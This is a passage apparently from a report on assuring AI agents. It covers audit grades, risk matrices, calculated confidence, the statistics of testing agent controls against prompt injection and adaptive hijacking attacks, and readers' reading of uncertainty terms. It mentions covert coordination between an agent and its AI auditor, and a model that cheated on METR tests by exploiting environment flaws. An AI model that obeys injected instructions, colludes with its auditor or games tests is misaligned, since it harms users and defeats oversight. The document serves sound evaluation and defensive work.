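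The argument holds only if equal labels mean comparable strength on all three axes. Taking the lowest grade as the overall grade still works if all the axes are relabelled together, but not if one is relabelled alone. Suppose a committee splits grade 1 on the principal axis into two grades, one for a team in the same department and one for a team elsewhere in the company. Every higher grade on that axis moves up by one. An outside firm with grades of 2, 3 and 3 now has 3, 3 and 3, so its overall grade rises from 2 to 3 although the audit has not changed.

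Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and give an example from their own model. An audit with grades of 1, 2 and 3 has its lowest grade on the principal axis, where the auditor reports 60% of the faults it finds. Its lowest modelled figure is on the substrate axis, where the auditor catches 50.9% of the faults that the agent missed. A company that relied on the grades would therefore focus on the wrong weakness.

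#### Different audits with the same grade

The model concerns an agent that checks purchase orders and invoices. It covers four classes of fault: prompt injection, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator rewriting the log, and covert coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. For each fault the agent has missed, the model multiplies the chance that the auditor catches it by the chance that the auditor reports it. The result is zero if the records could not reveal that kind of fault.

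| Audit | Grades | Overall | Injection | Invoice | Log | Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Internal team, unrelated AI, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
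| Regulator's auditor, unrelated AI, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |

The first three audits all have grade 0, but they find an average of 0.0%, 3.0% and 29.2% of the missed faults. The outside firm's average comes mostly from one class, because tamper-evident records expose a rewritten log whatever model the auditor uses. The two audits at grade 1 differ even more in the worst case. An attacker who knew that the regulator's auditor relied on the provider's logs could choose one of the two faults that this auditor never sees.

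Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the parameters behind these figures rather than measuring them. For the internal team, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. Such an auditor catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the 9.9% to the 5.9% in the table. Across the values they consider for these two assumptions, that figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting any of the figures as the expected performance of a real audit. The zeros for the internal team's last two fault classes don't depend on either assumption, because the provider's logs cannot reveal those faults.

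Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the overall grade accounts for 77% of the variance in worst-case detection. When two audits have different overall grades, the one with the higher grade has better worst-case detection in 70.5% of pairs, the same in 24.2% and worse in 5.4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that auditors should publish all three grades, with the overall grade only as a summary.

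They are also cautious about using grades as pass marks. Their provisional minimum for high-risk systems is a 2 on every axis, which gives 45.8% in the worst case. The internal team with unrelated AI and hardware-backed records reaches 51.6% but fails the minimum because it reports to the company's own management. A fixed minimum doesn't let a strong axis make up for a slightly weak one.

#### How the rule compares with an average

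Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their own rule against alternatives, using the model's worst-case detection as the true value. They put every rule's output and the true value on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often each rule overrated or underrated an audit.

| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Average of the grades | 92.2% | 4.7% |
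| Full credit only for 3, 3, 3 | 0.0% | 35.9% |

The average does badly here, and a weighted sum does about as badly, giving too much credit in 90.6% of cases. However, the average ranks the audits almost as well as the lowest grade. The rank correlation with worst-case detection is 0.68 for the average, 0.69 for the lowest grade and 0.71 for the product. If a self-review is assumed to report 20% of the faults it finds instead of none, the average ranks the audits better than the lowest grade, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.58.

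The objection from the start of this section also applies to this test. Putting grades on a scale from 0 to 1 treats grade 1 as a third of full assurance, which is a choice about how far apart the grades are. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that averaging did worst under every rescaling they tried, so the finding about excess credit is fairly robust within the model. Their other reasons for using the lowest grade are that it gives too little credit less often than the other cautious rules do and that readers can see which axis is weakest.

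#### Counting auditors

A company might try to raise a low substrate grade by adding more AI auditors. In the model, the chance that k reviewers from the same family all miss a fault is

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

where γ is the chance that a shared component makes all of them miss it, and q is the chance that one of them misses it for its own reasons. The second term soon becomes negligible as k grows, but γ remains. If each reviewer alone misses 10% of faults, any number of reviewers identical to the agent would still miss 9.0%. Reviewers from different vendors would miss 4.6%. Two fully independent reviewers would miss only 1.0%.

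Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that the 4.6% figure is an upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived it from a panel of nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The same data also fit a model in which some faults are harder to find than others, and in that model the share of faults that every reviewer misses keeps falling as the panel grows. Nine reviewers would all miss the same 0.94% of faults under that model, compared with 4.64% under the original one. Which model is right cannot be determined from data on pairs of reviewers, so nobody yet knows how much a third or fourth AI auditor adds.

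#### Independence and coverage

The grading protocol has seven steps, from an inventory of the agent's tools and permissions to a published report. A named human must sign the opinion. If a vendor does not disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

None of the three grades describes how much the records cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state, for each important record, whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. For example, a tamper-proof log of refunds made through Company A's website would provide no evidence about refunds that staff issue by phone.

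### Risk matrices and reversed rankings

Many organisations use a table to derive one level from two others. The best-studied example is the risk matrix, which assigns a priority such as low, medium or high based on how likely an event is and how severe it would be. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices*, examined the mathematics of these matrices and noted that little research had checked whether they improve decisions.

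Cox starts from three modest requirements, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains in detail:

- Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category.
- If probability and severity rise gradually together, the category should not jump from bottom to top without passing through a middle one.
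- Equal risks should get equal categories, at least at the two extremes.

If risk means probability multiplied by loss, these requirements leave only one way to fill in a three-by-three table with three categories. Here it is for losses of up to $10,000.

| Probability | Loss below $3,333 | Loss of $3,333–$6,667 | Loss above $6,667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 67% | Low | Medium | High |
| 33%–67% | Low | Medium | Medium |
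| Below 33% | Low | Low | Low |

Even this table can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one failure of a refund agent has a 32% chance and would cost $9,500, for an expected loss of $3,040. Another has a 35% chance and would cost $3,500, for an expected loss of $1,225. The table rates the first failure low and the second medium.

Moving the boundaries would change which risks the table ranks in the wrong order, but it would still rank some wrongly. A 30% chance of losing $10,000 and a 60% chance of losing $5,000 have the same expected loss. Combinations with equal expected loss lie on a curve, but the table's cells have straight edges, so some of these curves must cross from one category into another.

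The errors become worse if probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent failures are minor and rare ones are severe. If every risk a company faced resembled one of the two refund failures, the table would get every comparison between the two kinds wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right. This is the basis of Cox's finding that a matrix can be worse than a random choice.

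Tables used in practice are often further from the ideal than this one. A review in JPT, an oil industry journal, found that most of the papers it examined had tables that were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Defenders of risk matrices accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the worse-than-random problem on public health data about contaminated blood transfusions. They confirmed the problem in theory but found that its practical effect was limited, and they advised against abandoning matrices altogether. Their single case shows that the problem need not be frequent, but it cannot establish how common the problem is elsewhere. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of matrices, lists the usual reasons for using them: they are simple and intuitive, and they work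 when there is little or no data.

Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, gave a more specific defence in the comments on Eight to Late's article. He explained that his team defined the five levels on each axis in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion, and that a board then used the cell to decide what action to take, without multiplying anything. Cox's results apply less strongly to this use, because the levels are not meant to rank expected losses across the whole programme. However, the levels are not comparable across systems, because a 4 for propulsion is defined differently from a 4 for another system.

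A table that assigns ratings such as "moderate assurance" from depth and coverage has the same limit. Cox's proofs compare a table's ratings with a true quantity, probability multiplied by loss. No one has defined such a quantity for depth and coverage, so the theorem cannot show that the table ranks two audits wrongly, and the table's author cannot show that it ranks them correctly. The table may still be adequate for separating a week of reading documents from a year of testing, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two similar audits.

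### Stating confidence as a probability

Probabilities avoid the problem of unknown distances, because the step from 80% to 90% is the same size as the step from 70% to 80%. There are also established rules for combining probabilities. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes probability among several perspectives on confidence in an assurance case, alongside logical soundness. An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a main claim through smaller claims.

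An assurance argument can contain two kinds of probability. One is part of the claim itself, as in "The flagging model misses fewer than 3% of requests", and test results can support it directly. The other is an assessor's degree of belief in the claim, as in "I am 90% sure that this claim is true". This degree of belief is a measure of assurance strength, and it is subjective even when good data inform it.

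Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make a practical case for the second kind. Assessors can see where doubt is concentrated in an argument, compare two arguments, and decide whether more evidence is worth its cost. They can also include the possibility that the argument is wrong in an estimate of risk:

risk = P(argument is right) × risk if right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if wrong

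Suppose Company A's argument supports a rate of one unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because someone overlooked a route to the payment service, the rate is one in 100. An auditor who is 95% confident in the argument should expect about six in 10,000, mostly because of the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. The company could not make this calculation from a rating of "high assurance".

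The difficulty is getting from the smaller claims to the main one. Suppose that Company A's auditor is 99% confident that the rule's code is correct, 90% confident that all 14 routes pass through it, and 95% confident that the code under review is the code in use. If the three claims are independent, multiplying these figures gives about 85% confidence that all three are true. A more cautious method adds the doubts of 1%, 10% and 5% and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives at least 84% whether or not the claims are independent.

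Multiplying confidences and adding doubts both give results that are too pessimistic in a long argument. With 20 claims at 95% each, multiplication gives 36% confidence, and adding the doubts leaves zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these methods and now reserve them for special cases. In their new method, the calculation depends on how the claims relate to one another. For example, two different kinds of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence, while confidence in claims that each cover a separate part of a larger claim is combined as a weighted average. This averaging is valid because the numbers are probabilities. They point out that an earlier method by Yamamoto applies the same formula to ratings from −2, "strongly unsatisfied", to 2, "strongly satisfied", without justifying it.

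### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) reviewed twelve methods of this kind, including Yamamoto's, in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had an unsuitable example.

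In many of the counterexamples, strong claims hide a weak one. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, their average is 90.5%. The weak claim might be that there are no unchecked routes to the payment service, and an attacker needs only one such route.

Other results depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author replaces the first claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

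In a third example, a method by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on confidence that its list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list from 85% to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose from 89.460% to 89.996%. When they cut it to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. The result barely depends on confidence in the hazard list, although its three decimal places suggest great precision.

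Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method is not vulnerable to these examples. Assessors calculate a probability only after they have examined objections and confirmed that the argument is logically sound. A claim with 5% confidence would stop the process before that calculation. In the hazard example, their method multiplies by confidence in the list, giving 76.5% when that confidence is 85% and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. They consider the example of ten smaller claims contrived, because splitting one test campaign into ten would leave each part with less evidence and therefore less confidence.

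The reply deals well with extreme cases but less well with moderate ones. If an assessor accepted one claim as true with only 60% confidence and 19 others with 95%, the average would fall only from 95% to 93.25%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the 60% when they look at that part of the argument. A buyer who receives only the final figure cannot notice it, just as a buyer who sees only Ghanem and Al-Bander's overall grade cannot see the three axes.

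Graydon and Holloway also objected that the twelve methods had little evidence behind them, a problem that a better formula cannot solve alone. Most had only an illustrative example. The other evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither could show that the results were accurate enough to justify putting a critical system into service. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby offer derivations and worked examples instead, so that request is still unmet. Qualitative levels face the same objection, since the critique of calculated confidence contains no evidence that an assessor's "high" is more accurate than a calculated figure.

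In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with harmful cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify confidence in the argument, although trying to do so led to improvements in it. They used language models instead of a panel of human experts to make the estimates for individual pieces of evidence more transparent and easier to reproduce. Ghanem and Al-Bander's work suggests that models that share components may agree because they have the same blind spots. A narrow range of estimates would therefore be weak evidence that the estimates are right.

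Bloomfield and Rushby published their new rules for combining claims ten months after that study. The rules change how an assessor uses the estimates, but the assessor still has to justify them, which Barrett and colleagues found difficult.

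## What tests of agent controls measure

An estimate of a control's failure rate is easier to justify when it comes from testing that control. The estimate still depends on choices the tester makes beforehand, so two careful testers can get very different numbers for the same control.

### From a claim to a failure rate

Suppose Company B claims that its flagging model misses fewer than 3% of split refunds. The table shows a fictional test of that claim and some alternatives that would change the result.

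| Choice | Company B's test | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 300 split refunds modelled on last year's orders | Requests from people who are trying to fool the model |
| Attempts | One per refund | Up to 100 rewordings of each request |
| Scoring rule | A late flag counts as a catch | A late flag counts as a miss |
| Legitimate cases | 300 ordinary refunds that need no approval | None |

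Each test refund arrives in three parts. The model flags 264 of the 300 refunds before any money goes out, flags 30 only at the last part, and never flags the other 6. The miss rate is 2% if a late flag counts as a catch and 12% if it counts as a miss. Excluding the refunds flagged late gives 2.2%. A company that could pick the rule after seeing the results would probably not pick the one that gives 12%.

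The test includes legitimate cases because a model that flags every request would never miss one that needs approval. Suppose Company B handles 10,000 refund requests a month, of which 100 need approval. If the model misses 3% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, employees would review 97 requests that need approval and 495 that don't. They may start to approve everything without reading it, which would undo the benefit of a low miss rate.

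The AI developer Anthropic reports both refusals of malicious requests and completions of acceptable ones in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests. In one test of coding agents, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious requests and completed 99.82% of benign and dual-use ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests, 92.37%, but completed only 91.55% of the others. A buyer who compared only refusal rates would choose Sonnet 5, even though it failed to complete about one in twelve of the benign and dual-use requests.

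### How scoring changes the result

Scoring had a much larger effect when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The test measured the model's capability, not a control. The result is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate is about 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raises it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours.

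METR considers none of these figures robust. The 95% interval for the lowest is 5 to 40 hours, which excludes the other two. Such an interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule but not uncertainty about which rule is right.

Most published security tests of agents concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 AI models. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

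In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For a company that would lose money whether or not its agent disclosed the action, the relevant comparison is 16% with 2%. That gap is about eightfold, compared with seventeenfold when concealment is also required.

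The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try out attacks before submitting one for scoring, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Testers often use an AI model as the scorer, and its mistakes affect the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give this relation for the average result:

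measured rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

Here a is the share of successful attacks that the scorer counts as successes, and b is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer is right about 80% of the results for both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the scorer makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

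False successes matter most when real ones are rare. If Company B's model truly misses 1% of split refunds, a scorer that correctly labels 95% of the misses but also labels 2% of the catches as misses will give a miss rate of about 2.9%.

An attack that a control misses may also do no harm. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects prompt injection, tests for this by running the attacks against AI models to see whether the models obey. The author then subtracts how often the models behave the same way without an attack.

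### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose testers send Company B's model 300 independent split refunds and it flags them all in time. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The testers can therefore be 95% confident, using a one-sided bound, that the miss rate is below about 1%. A two-sided 95% interval for the same results has an upper limit of about 1.2%, so a report has to state which it uses.

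If a control misses none of the test cases, the one-sided bound on its miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

If the model misses three of the 300, the observed rate is 1%, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The upper end is just low enough to support Company B's claim of less than 3%. Reporting the result as "1.00%" would imply more precision than the test provides.

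Shared bands with limits at 10%, 1% and 0.1% would hide the decimal places, but a single miss could change a model's band. With no misses in 300 cases, the model just qualifies for "below 1%". One miss raises the one-sided bound to about 1.6%, which puts the model in the "below 10%" band with controls that may fail five times as often. An auditor who reports the band along with the number of misses and cases avoids both problems.

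### Related cases and repeated attempts

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Testers often break that assumption by writing a few requests and producing many variants of each. If Company B's 300 cases are 30 refund requests, each worded ten ways, and the model always treats the ten versions alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases. With no misses, the upper bound would then be 9.5% instead of 1%.

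A common remedy is to keep related cases together when calculating the interval. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, does this with bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original results to see how much the rate varies. But bootstrapping fails when there are no misses, because every new sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. Results based on very few misses are also fragile, and *Confidently Wrong* does not estimate the severity of a detector's misses when there are fewer than ten.

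Repeated attempts raise a different question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A customer who can keep rewording a refund request is therefore a much greater threat to Company B's model than one who tries only once. Company A's rule gives the same answer every time, so repeating a blocked request gains the customer nothing.

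Published results tend to rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Formula, using 4.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. If half of Company B's cases fail on 2% of attempts and the other half never fail, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of cases will have failed at least once after 100 attempts. Testers who want a rate for 100 attempts should therefore measure it directly.

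Anthropic's system card gives results by attempt and by scenario. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The figures are for Claude Opus 5 in its extended thinking mode. The added safeguards are filters that inspect incoming material and, for the browser, also block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
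|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded, yet attackers broke 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. The formula would have predicted 27. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added the safeguards to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful coding attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Changes this small may be due to chance, but a developer who reported only one measure could make the safeguards look either helpful or harmful.

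The upper bound supported by the browser result also depends on whether the attempts were independent. If all 1,290 were, zero successes would support an upper bound of about 0.23% on the success rate. Ten attempts on the same scenario are probably related, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2.3%. Even that bound applies only to similar scenarios and attacks, because the developers selected the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from customers' use.

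### Attackers who adapt

More test cases do not help if the attacker changes method after the test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how large the effect can be. The evaluators tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which the agent encounters hidden malicious instructions while doing ordinary tasks.

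The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The CAISI team and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On tasks they had set aside, the strongest new attack succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time. More tests with the old attacks would have narrowed the interval around 11% and made the result more misleading.

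Across five malicious tasks in the evaluation, the average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because a low success rate for the ransom task may matter more than a high one for the email task.

Fixed tests also lose value as developers improve their models. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), selected attacks from an earlier competition produced violations in 20% to 60% of the test behaviours after one attempt and, for most models, in nearly all of them after ten. By 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the benchmark from that competition because its models were at or near a perfect score. A perfect score on an old test may mean that the model resists attacks in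 general, or only the attacks in that test.

An adaptive test, by contrast, can overstate how often attacks succeed in practice. Anthropic gives its attackers many attempts and, in some tests, lets them develop their attacks on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose them. The attack success rate is still useful for finding weak points.

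### Microsoft's bank-support demonstration

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes tests of two controls that protect a fictional bank's support agent. One is a fixed rule and the other is an AI classifier, and they resemble the controls of Company A and Company B. For each control, the developers chose test cases in advance and ran the same cases on the original agent, a version with stricter written instructions, and a version with the new control.

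The fixed rule requires the agent to verify authorisation before reading or changing a sensitive customer's data. The bank's original check worked for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records came later and never used it. On 72 test prompts, the original agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases. Stricter instructions reduced this to 6%, and a common rule for all services reduced it to 0%. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate work.

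If all 72 prompts count towards these rates, the difference between 8% and 6% is only two prompts, and zero violations are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 4%. As with Company A's rule, reading the code and checking that every service uses it gives better evidence than more prompts would. If all the prompts had been about deposit accounts, the test would probably have found no fault.

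The classifier is meant to catch people who pressure the agent by claiming authority they have not proved. No field in the request distinguishes them from legitimate customers, so a fixed rule cannot identify them. On 120 new cases, both the classifier and the stricter instructions reduced violations to 0%. The agent mishandled 47% of legitimate work under the stricter instructions, compared with 27% with the classifier. The original agent also mishandled 27%, so the classifier added no net errors of this kind, although that rate is still high for a bank.

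These results do not show whether the rule or the classifier is the better control, because the two were tested on different cases. Microsoft also states that the cases are synthetic and that the results illustrate a way of working. They are not an industry benchmark or an estimate of how often such failures happen in real use.

### Which comparisons the numbers allow

Tests are most reliable for comparing versions of a control under the same conditions. In an earlier test of agents that use a web browser, Anthropic ran the same kind of automated attacker against three versions of its safeguards. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. Each figure came from at least about 2,200 attempts. The difference between no safeguards and the old ones could be chance, but the drop from 7.6% to 1.4% is far too large to be.

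Smaller tests often cannot distinguish between two versions of a model. Suppose Company B's old model misses three of 300 cases and its new model misses none. If the models were equally good, all three misses would still fall on the same model about a quarter of the time. The company should also withhold some cases from the people who improve the model, or they may fix only the failures in the test.

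Comparing products on a shared test is harder. Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they describe the same kind of success and each test measures it accurately. They criticise a study in which one attack method got 392 tries at each request and another got one scored result. The study reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second, but the extra tries could explain much of the difference.

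A newer prompt-injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers, tests every model with the same attacks and number of attempts. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. That difference would favour the competitors, so it cannot explain Opus 5's lead. An independent repeat would still be useful, because Anthropic developed the model that did best.

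Large differences on a shared test are more trustworthy than exact ranks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate. When they reran a selection of successful attacks against all the models, two other models had higher rates than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), including Qwen3 VL (53%). Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate both times.

Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable, even when they are identical. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7%. Claude Opus 5 has the same rate in the browser test without added safeguards. But OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, whereas Anthropic used an adaptive evaluation with 129 browser scenarios. Shared failure-rate bands would have the same problem unless the industry also agreed on the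 attacks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. For example, a control that fails 1% of the time per attempt could be rated "below 10%" in a report that counts single attempts and far above 10% in one that allows many.

None of these tests directly measures how a control performs in use. Dziemian and colleagues calculate a narrow 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents that use tools. But they warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments, because the attackers spread their effort unevenly and knew more about the agents than outsiders usually would.

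Company B could get closer by having employees review a random sample of last month's unflagged refunds. If they check 3,000 and find none that needed approval, refunds needing approval probably made up less than 0.1% of that month's unflagged refunds. This figure still depends on how many customers tried to cheat, so it reflects the company's risk as well as the strength of the control.

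## How readers interpret levels and numbers

A buyer acts on what they take a level or figure to mean, however carefully the auditor chose it. Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied how people read statements of confidence in climate reports, intelligence assessments and companies' sustainability reports. Their experiments did not involve AI agents, and many of the readers were students or members of the public, but the results still show which misreadings are common and which remedies help.

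### Official meanings and readers' meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a scale of words for how likely a statement is to be true. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. Because each word has a published number, researchers can check whether readers understand it as intended. This would be harder with "high assurance", which has no official probability.

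Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them reworded, and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw no definitions, and another could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two other groups saw a numerical range next to each probability term. In the table below, "words alone" covers the first two groups.

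| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, words alone | Median reading, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text used only words, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding numbers to the text reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, but still left many readers with the wrong idea. Some sentences contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely that … will not continue", which may have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

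Many readers also put the terms in the wrong order. When the text used only words, 64% of readers reversed at least one pair, and 50% still did when it included numbers. An ordinal scale conveys only order, so these readers misunderstood the only information it contains. Numbered levels such as AAL-1 to AAL-4 should reduce the problem if readers know which end of the scale is better.

The pattern also appears beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the terms improved understanding and made readers' interpretations more similar across languages.

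### Where the definition appears

In that survey, 27% of readings matched the official ranges when people had only a link to the table, compared with 40% when the range was in the text. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the link helped less because readers clicked on it only one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Each person gave a range for what the authors meant by a term, and the researchers calculated how far it overlapped the official range:

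overlap = width shared by both ranges ÷ width from the lowest to the highest value in either range

A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% when the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw no definitions and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after each term. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, helped much less.

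Some of that 66% may come from readers copying a range printed in front of them, so it does not prove that they would make better decisions, but it suggests that auditors should not rely on criteria in a separate document. A report on Company B's flagging model could instead say "moderate assurance (the auditors repeated 40 of the company's 400 tests)", so that the buyer sees the level and the main reason for it together.

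Another remedy is to define the words as readers already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what the IPCC's terms meant to them and built new scales from the answers. In one, "very likely" covers 75–100% and "likely" covers 40–75%. When the researchers applied the new scales to answers from British and Australian readers, at least 40% of estimates fell inside the matching range, compared with about 26% for the official IPCC scale.

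Part of this gain is automatic, because a range of 75–100% includes more answers than one of 90–100%. But under the wider range, "very likely" covers both a 78% chance and a 98% one, so an organisation that followed readers' usage would need an extra term for near-certainty.

Institutions can also define the same word differently. Ho and colleagues compared the scales used by a US and a British intelligence organisation and found that they differed on every phrase. "Very likely" meant 80–95% on the US scale and 75–85% on the British one, while "unlikely" meant 20–45% and 15–20%, respectively. Two audit schemes could define "moderate assurance" just as differently, and a buyer who saw the term on both certificates would have no reason to suspect it.

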